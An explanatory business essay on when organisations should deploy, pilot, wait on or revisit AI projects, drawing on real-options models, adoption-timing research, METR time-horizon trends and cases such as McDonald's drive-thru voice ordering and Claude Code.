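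The insurer should start now if the later upgrade would cost less than the £180,000 that today's system would save over the six months. It should also start now if the better version is more than about 17 months away, because by then today's system will have saved over £500,000, enough to cover the full price of replacing it.

Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, studied a firm that expects a series of improvements but doesn't know when they will arrive. They found that the firm should buy the best technology available once its own has fallen far enough behind. They also showed that a technology the firm was right to turn down can become worth buying later without improving, because the firm expects less from waiting if no advance comes for long enough. News of a discovery can instead delay purchases of technology already on sale.

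Delays in adopting new technology can be very long. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. The first major American producer adopted it in 1964, and its share of the country's steel capacity was only 12% by 1968 and 80% by 1980. The dates alone can't show whether some producers were waiting for the furnace to improve.

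Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found more direct support for Rosenberg among makers of printed circuit boards deciding whether to adopt a new way of mounting components. Uncertainty about future progress discouraged them from adopting the current version. Firms with more skill and knowledge were also less likely to adopt early.

The case for waiting is strongest for very long calculations. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take five years on a computer bought today. Someone who waits 22 months can buy a machine 2.3 times as fast, run the calculation in 26 months and finish a year earlier. If the calculation would take less than 26 months on today's machine, it is better to start now.

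Delaying a calculation loses little, because a half-finished one is useless and nobody learns much by watching it run. Delaying an AI system can lose more, since it may save money from its first month and its users learn from it.

### A model with three choices

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares deploying, running a pilot and waiting over two periods. In each period, an AI system in full use brings in

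A × k × m

before the cost of installing it. The frontier, m, stands for how good, reliable and cheap the best AI models are. The company's own capability, k, includes things like usable data, knowledge of the workflow and staff who can spot wrong answers. A is the economic importance of the work. Because the three multiply, a better model is worth more to a company that knows how to use it, and a company can't acquire that knowledge just by waiting for the model.

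In the published example, A is 1, the company's capability is 0.8 and today's frontier is 1, so the system would bring in 0.8 in the first period. A roll-out costs 2. The company expects the frontier to reach 1.8 by the second period, with a spread (σ) of 0.45, which gives a 90% chance that it will be between about 1.3 and 2.5. Money in the second period is worth 95% of the same amount today.

A company that deploys now pays 2 and earns 0.8 straight away. It also learns from running the system, which raises its capability to 1. But it has built the system around today's models, so it gains only part of any later improvement. *Upgrade capture*, or ρ (rho), is the share of later model improvement that an installed system gains without a rebuild. At ρ = 0.2, an improvement of 0.8 in the frontier is worth only 0.16 to this company. In the second period its system therefore earns 1.16, or 1.102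 in today's money, and deploying is worth

0.8 − 2 + 1.102 = −0.098

A company can wait at no cost, though it learns nothing while it waits. Once it has seen the new frontier, m, it goes ahead only if 0.8 × m is more than 2, so m has to be above 2.5.

A company that runs a pilot pays 0.12 and earns nothing in the first period, but its capability rises to 1.2. It can make money from a roll-out once the frontier passes 1.67, because 1.2 × 1.67 is about 2.

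| | Deploy now | Run a pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at the start | 2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Earnings in the first period | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability in the second period | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Frontier needed for a later roll-out | Already deployed | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Chance of a later roll-out | Already deployed | 57% | 5% |
| Value of the choice | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

The pilot is the best of the three options. In general, a pilot is better than waiting when what the organisation learns from it adds more to the value of the later decision than the pilot costs. Before its cost, this pilot is worth 0.237, compared with 0.014 for waiting, so the company could pay up to 0.223 for it, and it costs 0.12. If the model's roll-out cost of 2 represents the insurer's £500,000, the pilot costs £30,000 and would be worth running at any price up to about £56,000.

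Yet companies abandon about 43% of these pilots. Out of 100 pilots, 57 lead to roll-outs that gain an average of 0.41 each in today's money, or 23.7 in total, while the 100 pilots cost 12. The other 43 companies learned just as much, but the models didn't improve enough for them to use what they had learned.

Deploying now becomes the best choice once upgrade capture (ρ) passes about 0.48. At ρ = 0.8, it is worth 0.358, three times as much as the pilot. The insurer's upgrade capture would be high if switching to a new model only required rerunning its test claims, and low if leaving its supplier meant rewriting the connections to its records, retraining staff on new screens and repeating the legal checks.

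This flexibility is free in the model, but in practice it can make a system slower, more complicated and more expensive. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 lets the company replace a pilot worth 0.117 with a deployment worth 0.358, so it should pay no more than 0.241 for the change. For the insurer, that is about £60,000 on top of a £500,000 roll-out. If the flexibility costs more than that, the insurer should run the pilot instead.

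### How faster progress can favour a pilot

If the company in the published example learns that the future frontier will be 0.1 higher than it thought, the value of the pilot rises by about 0.065, but the value of deploying rises by only 0.019. A company that deploys is sure to benefit, but it captures only a fifth of the improvement. After a pilot, the company goes ahead in 57% of cases, and in those it gets the whole improvement, multiplied by its higher capability.

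*Pilot Early, Commit Late* calls this the "AI waiting paradox" because faster progress makes AI more valuable but also gives companies more reason to delay a full commitment. The name is slightly misleading for this example, because the advantage of waiting over deploying shrinks a little. The extra 0.1 adds only 0.004 to the value of waiting, since a company that has learned nothing will probably still not go ahead. Progress also never reduces the value of deploying in the model, and only makes it less attractive compared with an alternative that gains more.

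Larger changes in expected progress have more varied effects. The table applies the model's formulas to three expected frontiers, with ρ = 0.2 and everything else unchanged. The last column gives the upgrade capture at which deploying would become the best choice.

| Expected frontier | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait | Most a pilot is worth paying for | Upgrade capture needed to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
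| 1.4 | −0.174 | −0.103 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 0.223 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 0.686 | 0.73 |

A company that expects slow progress should wait rather than run a pilot, because better skills would rarely make a roll-out profitable. If it expects faster progress, the same pilot at the same price is a bargain.

The last column falls and then rises. At 1.4 there is little improvement to capture, so a deployed system needs most of it to break even. At 2.4 deploying is worth much more, but the pilot's value has risen by even more, so deploying needs a higher upgrade capture to beat it. This pattern depends on the chosen numbers.

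### How easily the ranking changes

Gaurav Tewari, who developed the model, invented all the numbers in the example to show that any of the three choices can be best. He is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. The formulas are easy to check, but the ranking of the three choices depends on some doubtful assumptions.

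The comparison depends heavily on the example's assumption that a pilot raises the company's capability by 0.4 and a full deployment by only 0.2. Yet according to the paper itself, the company may learn more from full deployment, because it faces real working conditions. If deployment also raised capability by 0.4, it would be worth 0.122 even at ρ = 0.2, slightly more than the pilot.

A pilot may teach an organisation more than a full roll-out if staff have time to study each mistake in the pilot but would be too busy to do so in the roll-out. But some problems appear only at scale. A flaw that affects one claim in 1,000 will probably not show up in a pilot on 500 claims, but it will affect about five claims a week in a system that handles 5,000.

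*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), a study of what companies tell investors on earnings calls, provides some support for learning from live use. In 47% of the calls with evidence that a company had adopted generative AI, the company said that earlier machine-learning or analytics capabilities had helped, and in 44% it mentioned existing data infrastructure. Companies seem to carry over what they built for older systems. But executives like to tell investors that past spending was worthwhile, and the calls can't show whether companies would have learned as much from a few pilots.

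The model also rests on the assumption that every pilot raises capability by the full 0.4. If a pilot instead produced either that full gain or nothing, it would need at least a 54% chance of success to beat waiting, since the gain is worth 0.223 and the pilot costs 0.12. A pilot whose results nobody writes down could easily fall below that.

Another simplification understates the value of pilots. The model counts the capability a pilot builds but not the information it reveals. If a pilot showed the insurer that its claims files were hopelessly messy, the model would give it no value unless staff also became better at using AI. The earlier two-stage calculation, by contrast, valued the insurer's pilot only for showing whether the system would work.

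Older models of technology adoption focus on information. In Richard Jensen's model, as Hoppe describes it, a firm receives a series of good or bad signals about a new technology and adopts it once it is confident enough. In Kevin McCardle's version, the firm pays for each signal, so it also stops looking and rejects the technology if its confidence falls low enough. A real pilot can provide both capability and information. Tewari says that adding uncertain results to his model would give experiments both kinds of value.

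A single number for the frontier also leaves out how unevenly models improve across tasks. The next model may be much better at writing software but hardly better at reading handwritten claim forms. For the insurer, m should therefore measure progress on claims like its own, which general test scores may not reflect.

### When rivals are a reason to hurry

The basic model leaves out competitors. An extension subtracts a cost of delay from the value of the pilot and of waiting, to account for customers, data rights or scarce specialists lost to a faster rival. In the published case, deploying is worth 0.215 less than the pilot, so it becomes the best choice if delay costs more than 0.215, or about a quarter of what the system would earn in its first period. All three choices would then lose money, with deploying losing the least.

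Larger immediate gains are a better reason to deploy. If the system brought in an extra 0.215 in its first period, deploying would be worth as much as the pilot and would also be profitable.

Economists disagree about whether competition usually speeds up adoption. In a model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, two firms can adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and the first to adopt gains an advantage. If one plans to adopt in June, the other does better by adopting in May, which gives the first a reason to adopt in April. They keep moving earlier until the higher price cancels out the advantage of being first.

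Hoppe's model adds doubt about whether the technology works, and both firms find out once one of them adopts it. They still race to adopt first if the technology will probably succeed, but each prefers the other to go first if it probably won't. A slightly lower chance of success can therefore turn the race into a waiting game and leave both firms better off.

An insurer that lets a rival try an AI tool first may never learn the result, but it can still benefit if the vendor uses the rival's experience to fix the tool.

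The evidence that Hoppe reviews is mixed. David Genesove found signs that American daily newspapers raced to adopt offset presses in the 1960s. A newspaper whose only local rival had closed was less likely to adopt the new press than one that still had a rival. Massoud Karshenas and Paul Stoneman found little evidence that the timing of British firms' purchases of computer-controlled machine tools depended on adoption by other firms. Expectations and firm size mattered more.

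For new products, being first may be a disadvantage. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 markets and found that latecomers did better on average and almost half of the pioneers failed. Their sample included failed pioneers. Earlier studies had left these out, so they probably made going first look safer than it was.

The freight company has little to fear if a rival adopts a quoting tool first, because it can probably buy a similar one next year. It would have more reason to hurry if early users were collecting data that latecomers couldn't get, or signing customers to long contracts. Managers who say the company must act now should be able to say what it would lose by waiting and roughly how much that is worth.

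### Have companies held back?

*Awaiting the Prompt?* (Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty about generative AI affects investment. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the study found that companies with workforces more exposed to the technology reduced investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. The researchers think these companies were waiting because they didn't yet know enough about how AI would affect them.

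*Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a related study of corporate bonds, describes ChatGPT's release as giving companies the option to reorganise their work around AI, without knowing what that will cost, how likely it is to succeed or how it will affect competition. Companies' borrowing costs rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI. The share prices of exposed companies rose too. Shareholders stand to gain most if AI works well, whereas lenders get back no more than they are owed and mainly face the risk that it goes badly.

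Higher borrowing costs could also have reduced investment, but a rise of 0.08 percentage points adds only $800 a year to the cost of a $1 million loan, so they probably explain little of the fall. A larger concern is that companies may have changed their plans instead of postponing them. For example, a company that expects AI to do much of its office work may invest less because it has decided not to build another office.

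Companies can also invest less without using less AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) suggests that most large American companies use AI through cloud services or by connecting to a supplier's model, so their AI adoption is largely separate from their spending on buildings and equipment. A company could cut that spending while running dozens of AI pilots, which is roughly what Tewari's model predicts uncertain companies will do.

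More recent data suggest the opposite. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured companies' exposure to AI in September 2025 and then looked at how their investment grew. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure had about 9.6% higher capital spending than companies that had spent the same amount the year before. Companies may have held back while generative AI was new and spent more once they understood it. But the two studies also measured exposure differently, and neither compared companies that ran pilots with companies that waited.

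It is also unclear how many companies face the large, unrecoverable cost in the model. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow at most firms, and consisted mainly of subscriptions. A company can cancel a subscription, so its unrecoverable cost is small. The supplier often upgrades the model without charging for a new installation, so the penalty for starting early is small too. If a subscription already saves more than the company spends on it, including staff time to check the AI's work, the company has little reason to wait for a better model.

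### When it is better to wait

Waiting is usually best when a company has little left to learn and the model is the main obstacle. Suppose the freight company has already written down its surcharge rules and collected 200 old quotes with the correct answers. If the tool still misreads the table, the company would probably see the same mistakes in another three-week pilot with the same model.

Ethan Mollick builds business games for teaching at the Wharton School, and his team spent years developing software to make them easier to build. When GPT-4 came out, he could do much of the same work by giving the model written instructions. In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, a 2024 issue of the newsletter One Useful Thing, he concluded that "we could have waited", but also that he couldn't have written good instructions without those years of building games by hand.

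Mollick compares an AI project to a trip to another star, where a faster ship that leaves later may overtake a crew that leaves today. One of his readers objected that the crew can't change engines on the way, whereas a team with an AI project can switch to each new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. The objection is strongest for projects with high upgrade capture. Mollick's custom software had much lower upgrade capture, because the new model replaced a large part of what the software did.

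A company can also start one part of a project and wait on another. Mollick reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, apparently told entrepreneurs not to build around GPT-4's limitations because the next model would fix most of them. Altman sells the models, so he benefits from optimism about them. Still, the advice makes sense for workarounds, which go out of date much sooner than a description of how the work is done. The freight company could ask its two senior clerks to write down the surcharge rules this month, and put off paying for a system to work around the current model's trouble with tables.

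## When does a shelved AI project deserve another try?

A shelved AI project deserves another try when whatever stopped it has probably changed and a new test costs little compared with the gain from a success. The freight company's poor result, for example, applies to only one model and one way of giving it the surcharge table. Managers who remember the result as "AI can't write our quotes" may still believe this long after the supplier has replaced the model.

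### Which failures expire?

A better model alone can rescue a project only if the model was the reason it failed. The model may have been too weak for the task, too unreliable to use without constant checking, or too expensive to run. Other projects failed because the company lacked the data or the permission to use it, or because nobody wanted the product.

| Why the project failed | What would have to change | Cheapest first check |
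|---|---|---|
| The model was too weak | A more capable model | Rerun the cases it got wrong |
| The model was too unreliable | A model that makes fewer mistakes | Rerun several hundred ordinary cases |
| The model cost too much | A lower price for the same quality | Multiply last time's usage by today's price |
| Data or permissions were missing | Somebody collects the data or grants access | Ask whether they have |
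| Nobody wanted the product | Users' needs, or the product itself | Ask the people who stopped using it |

A newer model may reduce the amount of data a company has to prepare. For example, it may read scanned contracts directly, while an older model needed their contents entered in a spreadsheet.

A project can also have two problems at once. Suppose the freight company estimates a 60% chance that the newest model can read its surcharge table, but only a 30% chance that the clerks have kept the table up to date. If these chances are independent, a retest has an 18% chance of success, and even a perfect model could not raise that above 30%. Managers who follow AI news can easily overlook the second problem.

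When a company drops a project, it can often find the cause of the failure with little work. The freight company could take 20 quotes with wrong surcharges, paste the correct rule into each request and run them again. If the new quotes are right, the tool lacked information. If they are still wrong, the model was too weak, and the company should keep those 20 quotes to test the next model.

### Why dropped options need occasional checks

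Decision theorists study this kind of choice with "bandit" problems, named after the slot machine's nickname, the one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play. In the standard version, a machine doesn't change while nobody plays it, so a gambler who has given up on one has no reason to return to it unless the others pay less than she expected.

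In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle described a *restless bandit*, a choice among options that change even while left alone. A gambler who walked away from a bad slot machine a year ago now knows less about it. It may be worth a coin to check it again, even if her current machine is still paying as well as before.

With many machines, the exact best strategy is usually too hard to calculate, so Whittle proposed an approximation. He scored each machine by the payment for leaving it alone that would make the gambler indifferent between playing it and not. If a neglected machine may have improved, its score can rise over time until it is worth playing again.

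Some shelved projects are worth retrying much more often than others. The insurer's chance of success with handwritten forms may rise with every new model, but the insurer can leave a project shelved if there was never much to gain from it.

### How good do the odds need to be?

Suppose the insurer shelved a tool for reading handwritten claim forms because the model made too many mistakes. A working tool would gain £300,000 after the cost of the roll-out. The insurer should try again if

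chance of success > cost of a retest ÷ gain from a success

If staff kept the old forms and the correct answers, a retest costs £5,000 and needs only a 1.7% chance of success to be worth running. If somebody deleted them, staff have to collect and transcribe new forms, which raises the cost to £60,000 and the required chance to 20%. The insurer could accept slightly worse odds if it keeps the new test set, because later retests would be cheap again.

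When the odds are this low, most tools that pass an imperfect retest will be useless, as with the insurer's 1% long shot. A pass should therefore lead to a longer trial, and the calculation should also include that trial's likely cost.

This rule compares one retest with none, but the insurer can retest as often as it likes. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that a new model will make the tool work, and that each month of delay after that loses £5,000 (the £300,000 spread over five years). If the insurer runs an accurate retest every month, it will spend an average of £167,000 on tests before one succeeds. If it retests every two years, it will spend only about £10,000 on tests but lose £65,000 by finding out late. The best interval is about eight months, at a total cost of £41,000 in tests and lost savings.

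The release of a major new model is a better trigger for retesting a shelved project than a set date. A company with many shelved projects can also group them by why they failed. If nine failed because the model couldn't read handwriting, the company can retest the cheapest one first and leave the other eight until that one passes.

### How quickly are models improving?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from one hour to eight hours (three doublings) in about 11 months, and about tenfold in a year.

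Progress has surprised even people who forecast it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admitted that by early March her forecast already looked much too low. A model released two and a half months after the previous leader had raised the horizon from about five hours to about 12. The range of error on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

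The pace of improvement is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the pace METR estimates, that factor equals only about four months of progress, so it should make little difference to a retest schedule.

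Even when the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, some doublings can be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A company whose tool quickly progressed to half-hour jobs shouldn't assume that five-hour jobs will follow as easily.

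### Why a software score may not carry over

The freight company's tool got four in five quotes right, far better than 50%, but the company still had to drop it. METR also measures the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which are shorter, but it has no reliable measure for 99%. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, so an unreliable tool should improve at a similar pace but become useful later.

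A model with an average success rate of 50% can also perform very differently from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks around that length, it always completed a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company can therefore learn more by running its own task several times than by looking up the average.

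METR's tasks also differ from most office work. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and include all the information needed to do them. The people whose times METR used for comparison were new to each task, whereas a clerk with ten years' experience knows the customers and the exceptions. A computer can mark most of the answers, but many jobs depend on other people and have no set answers to check against.

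Results from real work are lower and very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studied how coding agents perform in the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. Such uneven results inside one company give the insurer another reason to measure progress on its own claims.

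In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that time horizons based on benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the doubling rate METR reports. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

His comparison is rough because he estimated the benchmark horizons by converting scores from a different index of AI ability. Some tasks employees give an agent may also be impossible, which would make the agent look worse. But even if the true gap is only eightfold, a company that expects a benchmark gain to reach its own work immediately will be nearly a year early.

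Progress may be slower still on work that is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models did come closer than those of a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of AI ability had sped up since 2024, but warned that this might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The insurer should therefore expect a shelved claims sorter to be worth retesting sooner than a shelved tool for writing sensitive letters.

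### When the price was the problem

A project that failed only on price is the easiest to reconsider, because the company can start by recalculating the costs. Suppose the insurer spends £2 to sort a claim by hand. The AI system costs £1 a claim to run, and staff spend another £1.50 checking its work, so it loses 50p on every claim. If the price of running a system of the same quality falls by 90%, the total drops to £1.60 and the system saves 40p a claim. But if checking costs £2.10 a claim, the system will lose money even when the model is free.

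The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The price fell more than 280-fold in under two years, though this applies to models that are now old.

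Bills can rise while token prices fall, because newer systems do more work on each task. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. The insurer should therefore compare systems by the cost of sorting a claim rather than the price of a token.

### McDonald's tries voice ordering again

McDonald's began testing AI voice ordering at its drive-throughs in 2021. According to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, the company had bought the technology for an in-house laboratory, which it sold to IBM that year. The two companies then tested the system in more than 100 restaurants.

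Many customers complained about the AI drive-thru system that McDonald's tested with IBM, and some posted videos of its mistakes. The system added nine sweet teas to one order and kept adding chicken nuggets to another while the customers laughed and asked it to stop. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes the system picking up orders from neighbouring cars and having trouble with accents and dialects. McDonald's told restaurants to switch the system off by 26 July 2024.

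McDonald's said its work with IBM had given it "the confidence" that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future. The company had set out to learn whether the system would save money or speed up service, but CIO Dive noted that McDonald's did not say whether the test had succeeded or how it had judged the system.

McDonald's tried again two years later, this time with Google. ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) reported in June that the company was testing the new system, ArchIQ, at five American restaurants. It was still testing ArchIQ in October, as part of an $8.5 billion modernisation plan, according to Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026).

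The early results are hard to judge. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* cites a franchisee account on X that reported more than a million orders, about 90% of them completed without help from staff. A million orders is a lot for a newly announced test at five restaurants, so the count may include other sites or earlier trials. An order completed without help can also be wrong. McDonald's never published the accuracy of the IBM system, so outsiders can't tell how much better the new one is.

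The second attempt was still a reasonable bet. A better model could fix the trouble with accents and background noise, and McDonald's has about 13,600 American restaurants, which make 70% of their sales at the drive-through. If a working system saved $10,000 a year at each, the company would gain $136 million a year. A 4% chance of success would then be enough to justify a $5 million retest on the first year's savings alone, before the cost of the roll-out.

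Other objections to voice ordering have little to do with the model's accuracy. Restaurant Business warns that customers may resent a machine that seems to take somebody's job, and that McDonald's will lose a chance to greet people warmly while it is trying to improve its hospitality. A more accurate system could make these problems worse if it leads McDonald's to replace more staff.

The IBM trial probably left McDonald's with a useful list of things to test, such as accents, nearby cars and absurd quantities, but outsiders can't tell whether McDonald's used it. IBM may have gained more, since it owned the laboratory and went on to offer voice ordering to other chains. Google had developed a drive-through system with Wendy's, and McDonald's signed a wider deal with Google in December 2023, before ending the IBM test. McDonald's might have reached the same five-restaurant trial in 2026 without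 working with IBM.

McDonald's may also now find it harder to stop. PYMNTS reports that every McDonald's restaurant in America is getting Google computing equipment to prepare for a wider launch. Some of the equipment may have other uses, but if any of it is needed only for voice ordering, that money is being spent before the trial has finished.

### Claude Code before the models were ready

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and began experimenting with ways to use its models. He built what became Claude Code in a couple of days, as he explains in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He made it run in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, so that he wouldn't have to design an interface. In an early demonstration, he asked the model what music he was listening to, and it wrote a small program to find out.

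Cherny says the best the models could do for programmers at the time was "fancy autocomplete", which meant finishing a line someone had started. But he believed models could already do things that no product let them do, which he calls a "product overhang". The music demonstration supports this belief, since the model solved the problem in a way he wouldn't have considered. A team that had only tried to improve autocomplete could have blamed the model for a limit that came partly from the product.

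A fifth of Anthropic's engineers started using the tool on the day of its first internal release. The public release came five months after Cherny joined, and after that each new model improved the tool and brought in more users, according to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic never shelved Claude Code, though people sometimes describe it as an idea that had to wait for better models. Colleagues were using the prototype within days, so it passed its first test even with a weak model. It gave Anthropic regular users and a simple design that improved with each new model without a rebuild. Its history is better evidence for giving people a rough version early than for reviving a project that nobody used.

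Few companies could copy the conditions either, because Anthropic makes the models the tool runs on. The freight company can't influence the next model, and a clerk who tries a weak quoting tool may send a customer the wrong price.

Claude Code is also a risky example to generalize from because it succeeded. Cherny says his small team built several "weird ideas" without knowing whether they would work, and the ones he names are products that survived. If 500 teams had kept similar prototypes going and five had succeeded, we would now hear mostly from those five. To find out how often a retry succeeds, researchers would need a list of projects that companies shelved in 2024, including the ones that failed again and the ones that nobody retried.

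### Building for the next model

Some software companies now design products for models that don't exist yet. Rahul Sengottuvelu, technology chief at Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, says in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that the company aims for what models will be able to do in three to six months. At the pace METR measured, those models would handle tasks about two to three times as long. Ramp's engineers had repeatedly removed code that made up for a model's weaknesses, because newer models no longer needed it.

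The most useful part of this advice is to retry failed problems on new models, which takes little work. When Anthropic's Claude Fable model failed at a problem, Sengottuvelu wanted his staff to try the same problem on the next release. Cherny likewise gives every new model the same set of personal tests. The freight company could rerun its 20 failed quotes on a new model in an afternoon.

Building a whole system that won't work until the model improves is much riskier. Sengottuvelu suggests a team can "just ship it and wait", but he also says Ramp has to make its product work today to stay in business. Ramp looks for uses where a bug could do little harm, and it ran one new piece of code alongside the old version for weeks to compare them. The interview is also marketing for Anthropic, which benefits when customers build in advance for its next model.

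Whether to build early depends on how likely a good enough model is to arrive in time. Suppose the freight company could spend $100,000 and six months on a quoting system that needs a better model than today's. If that model arrives on time, the company will start saving $20,000 a month six months sooner than if it had waited, a gain of $120,000. If the model never gets good enough, the company loses the $100,000. Building early therefore needs at least a 45% chance of success. That threshold falls to 29% if half the money goes on things the company would use anyway, such as an up-to-date surcharge table and a set of checked quotes.

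## What turns a cheap experiment into an expensive one?

A cheap experiment becomes expensive when the company keeps paying for it after a bad result, or when it causes costs that nobody budgeted for. A company can also run so many cheap experiments that none gets enough attention to produce a clear answer.

The two-stage startup was a good investment only because the investor could stop after bad news. With the same figures, an investor has to drop at least three in four of the projects that get bad news to break even. So managers who usually give a failing project another chance can't justify starting one by saying they could always stop.

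### Projects that can never fail

Economists call the right to make a later business investment a *real option*, by analogy with financial options. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argued that the analogy often fails. Someone with an option to buy a share at $50 by the end of June can look up the share's price at any time, cannot raise it, and loses the option on 1 July. A manager running an AI pilot, by contrast, can change the tool, choose how to measure it and ask for more time.

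Adner and Levinthal trace the problem to the "impossibility of proving failure". A bad trial shows only that a tool didn't work on this task, in this form, in the time allowed. The freight company's team could truthfully say that its tool might do better with another month, another supplier or another job, such as answering complaints. The more freely a team can change the technology and the intended users, the harder it is to say that the project has failed.

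Executives and project managers also have different interests. An executive with thirty projects can easily lose one, but the loss may hurt the career of that project's manager. Adner and Levinthal call this the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". Managers at one technology firm spoke of projects on "death row", which the firm had formally decided to end but repeatedly spared.

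Option calculations can make this worse, because an option's calculated value rises with the time it has left to run. A team can therefore claim a higher value for an open-ended trial, even though the company is less likely to stop a trial that has no end date.

Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing the goal, the intended users and the deadline in advance, but they admit this has a drawback. If the freight company's tool turned out to be poor at quotes but excellent at spotting customers about to leave, the company would discard a valuable discovery by following a strict rule about quotes.

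In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied that the definition was too narrow. Managers set their criteria at the start, when they know least, so a company that can't revise them can't use what it learns. The choices to shrink a project, delay it or put it to another use also have value. They blamed disasters such as the online grocer Webvan on undisciplined use of options reasoning, and pointed out that many such projects had gone ahead at full speed instead of in stages.

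In one example, a company planned to spend heavily on systems for Bluetooth, the short-range wireless technology, because it expected millions of devices to use Bluetooth within three years. In 2001 McGrath helped the team switch to small jobs for customers who would pay to solve an existing problem. The company later closed the venture and moved the project into an existing business, which was easier because the company had spent less.

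This case partly supports both sides. Staging the investment saved money, but the project survived by changing its purpose, which is what worried Adner and Levinthal. In a reply, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004), they complained that their critics treated stopping as a simple matter of implementation and ignored what a company gives up by becoming good at stopping projects.

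How strictly a company should hold a team to its original goal depends on the project. A company testing a quoting tool knows what job it wants done, so it loses little by keeping the goal fixed. A company looking for a new AI product should expect surprises and leave more room for them. Either can let a team pursue a new goal as long as it counts as a new project, with its own budget and deadline. If the freight team wants to work on complaints next, its proposal has to compete with everyone else's, and the company still records the quoting trial as a failure.

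### Why professional investors keep paying

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, examined American venture investments between 1989 and 2004. Venture capital firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though expected returns were falling and their contracts let them walk away between rounds.

Some of this could be sensible, because a startup that has survived three rounds may be less risky, and investors may accept a lower return for lower risk. But Guler also studied how the investors made their decisions, and her findings pointed to politics inside the firms and pressure from co-investors and the people who supplied the money.

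In AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), a venture capitalist admits that his firm had given another round of funding to every startup in which it made an early "seed" investment, including a few that he calls "marginal or outright bad". It did so largely to protect its reputation, because investors who back only one in ten of their startups again may stop hearing about good ones. Managers face a similar problem when they have to cancel the pilot of a colleague whose support they will need next month.

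Signs of failure are also more ambiguous than signs of progress, according to *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (Guler, 2007). Guler's companion thesis, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, found that venture firms were about equally good at managing successful investments but differed in their ability to end failing ones. Those that were better at stopping did better in the long run, and they tended to have more experience and fewer spare resources.

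In *Venture Capitalists may not be so good at stopping failing projects* (McGrath, 2007), Rita McGrath called Guler's main finding "sobering" because she was among those who had recommended ruthlessly shutting down uncertain projects. She suspected that ordinary companies would be far worse at this than venture capitalists.

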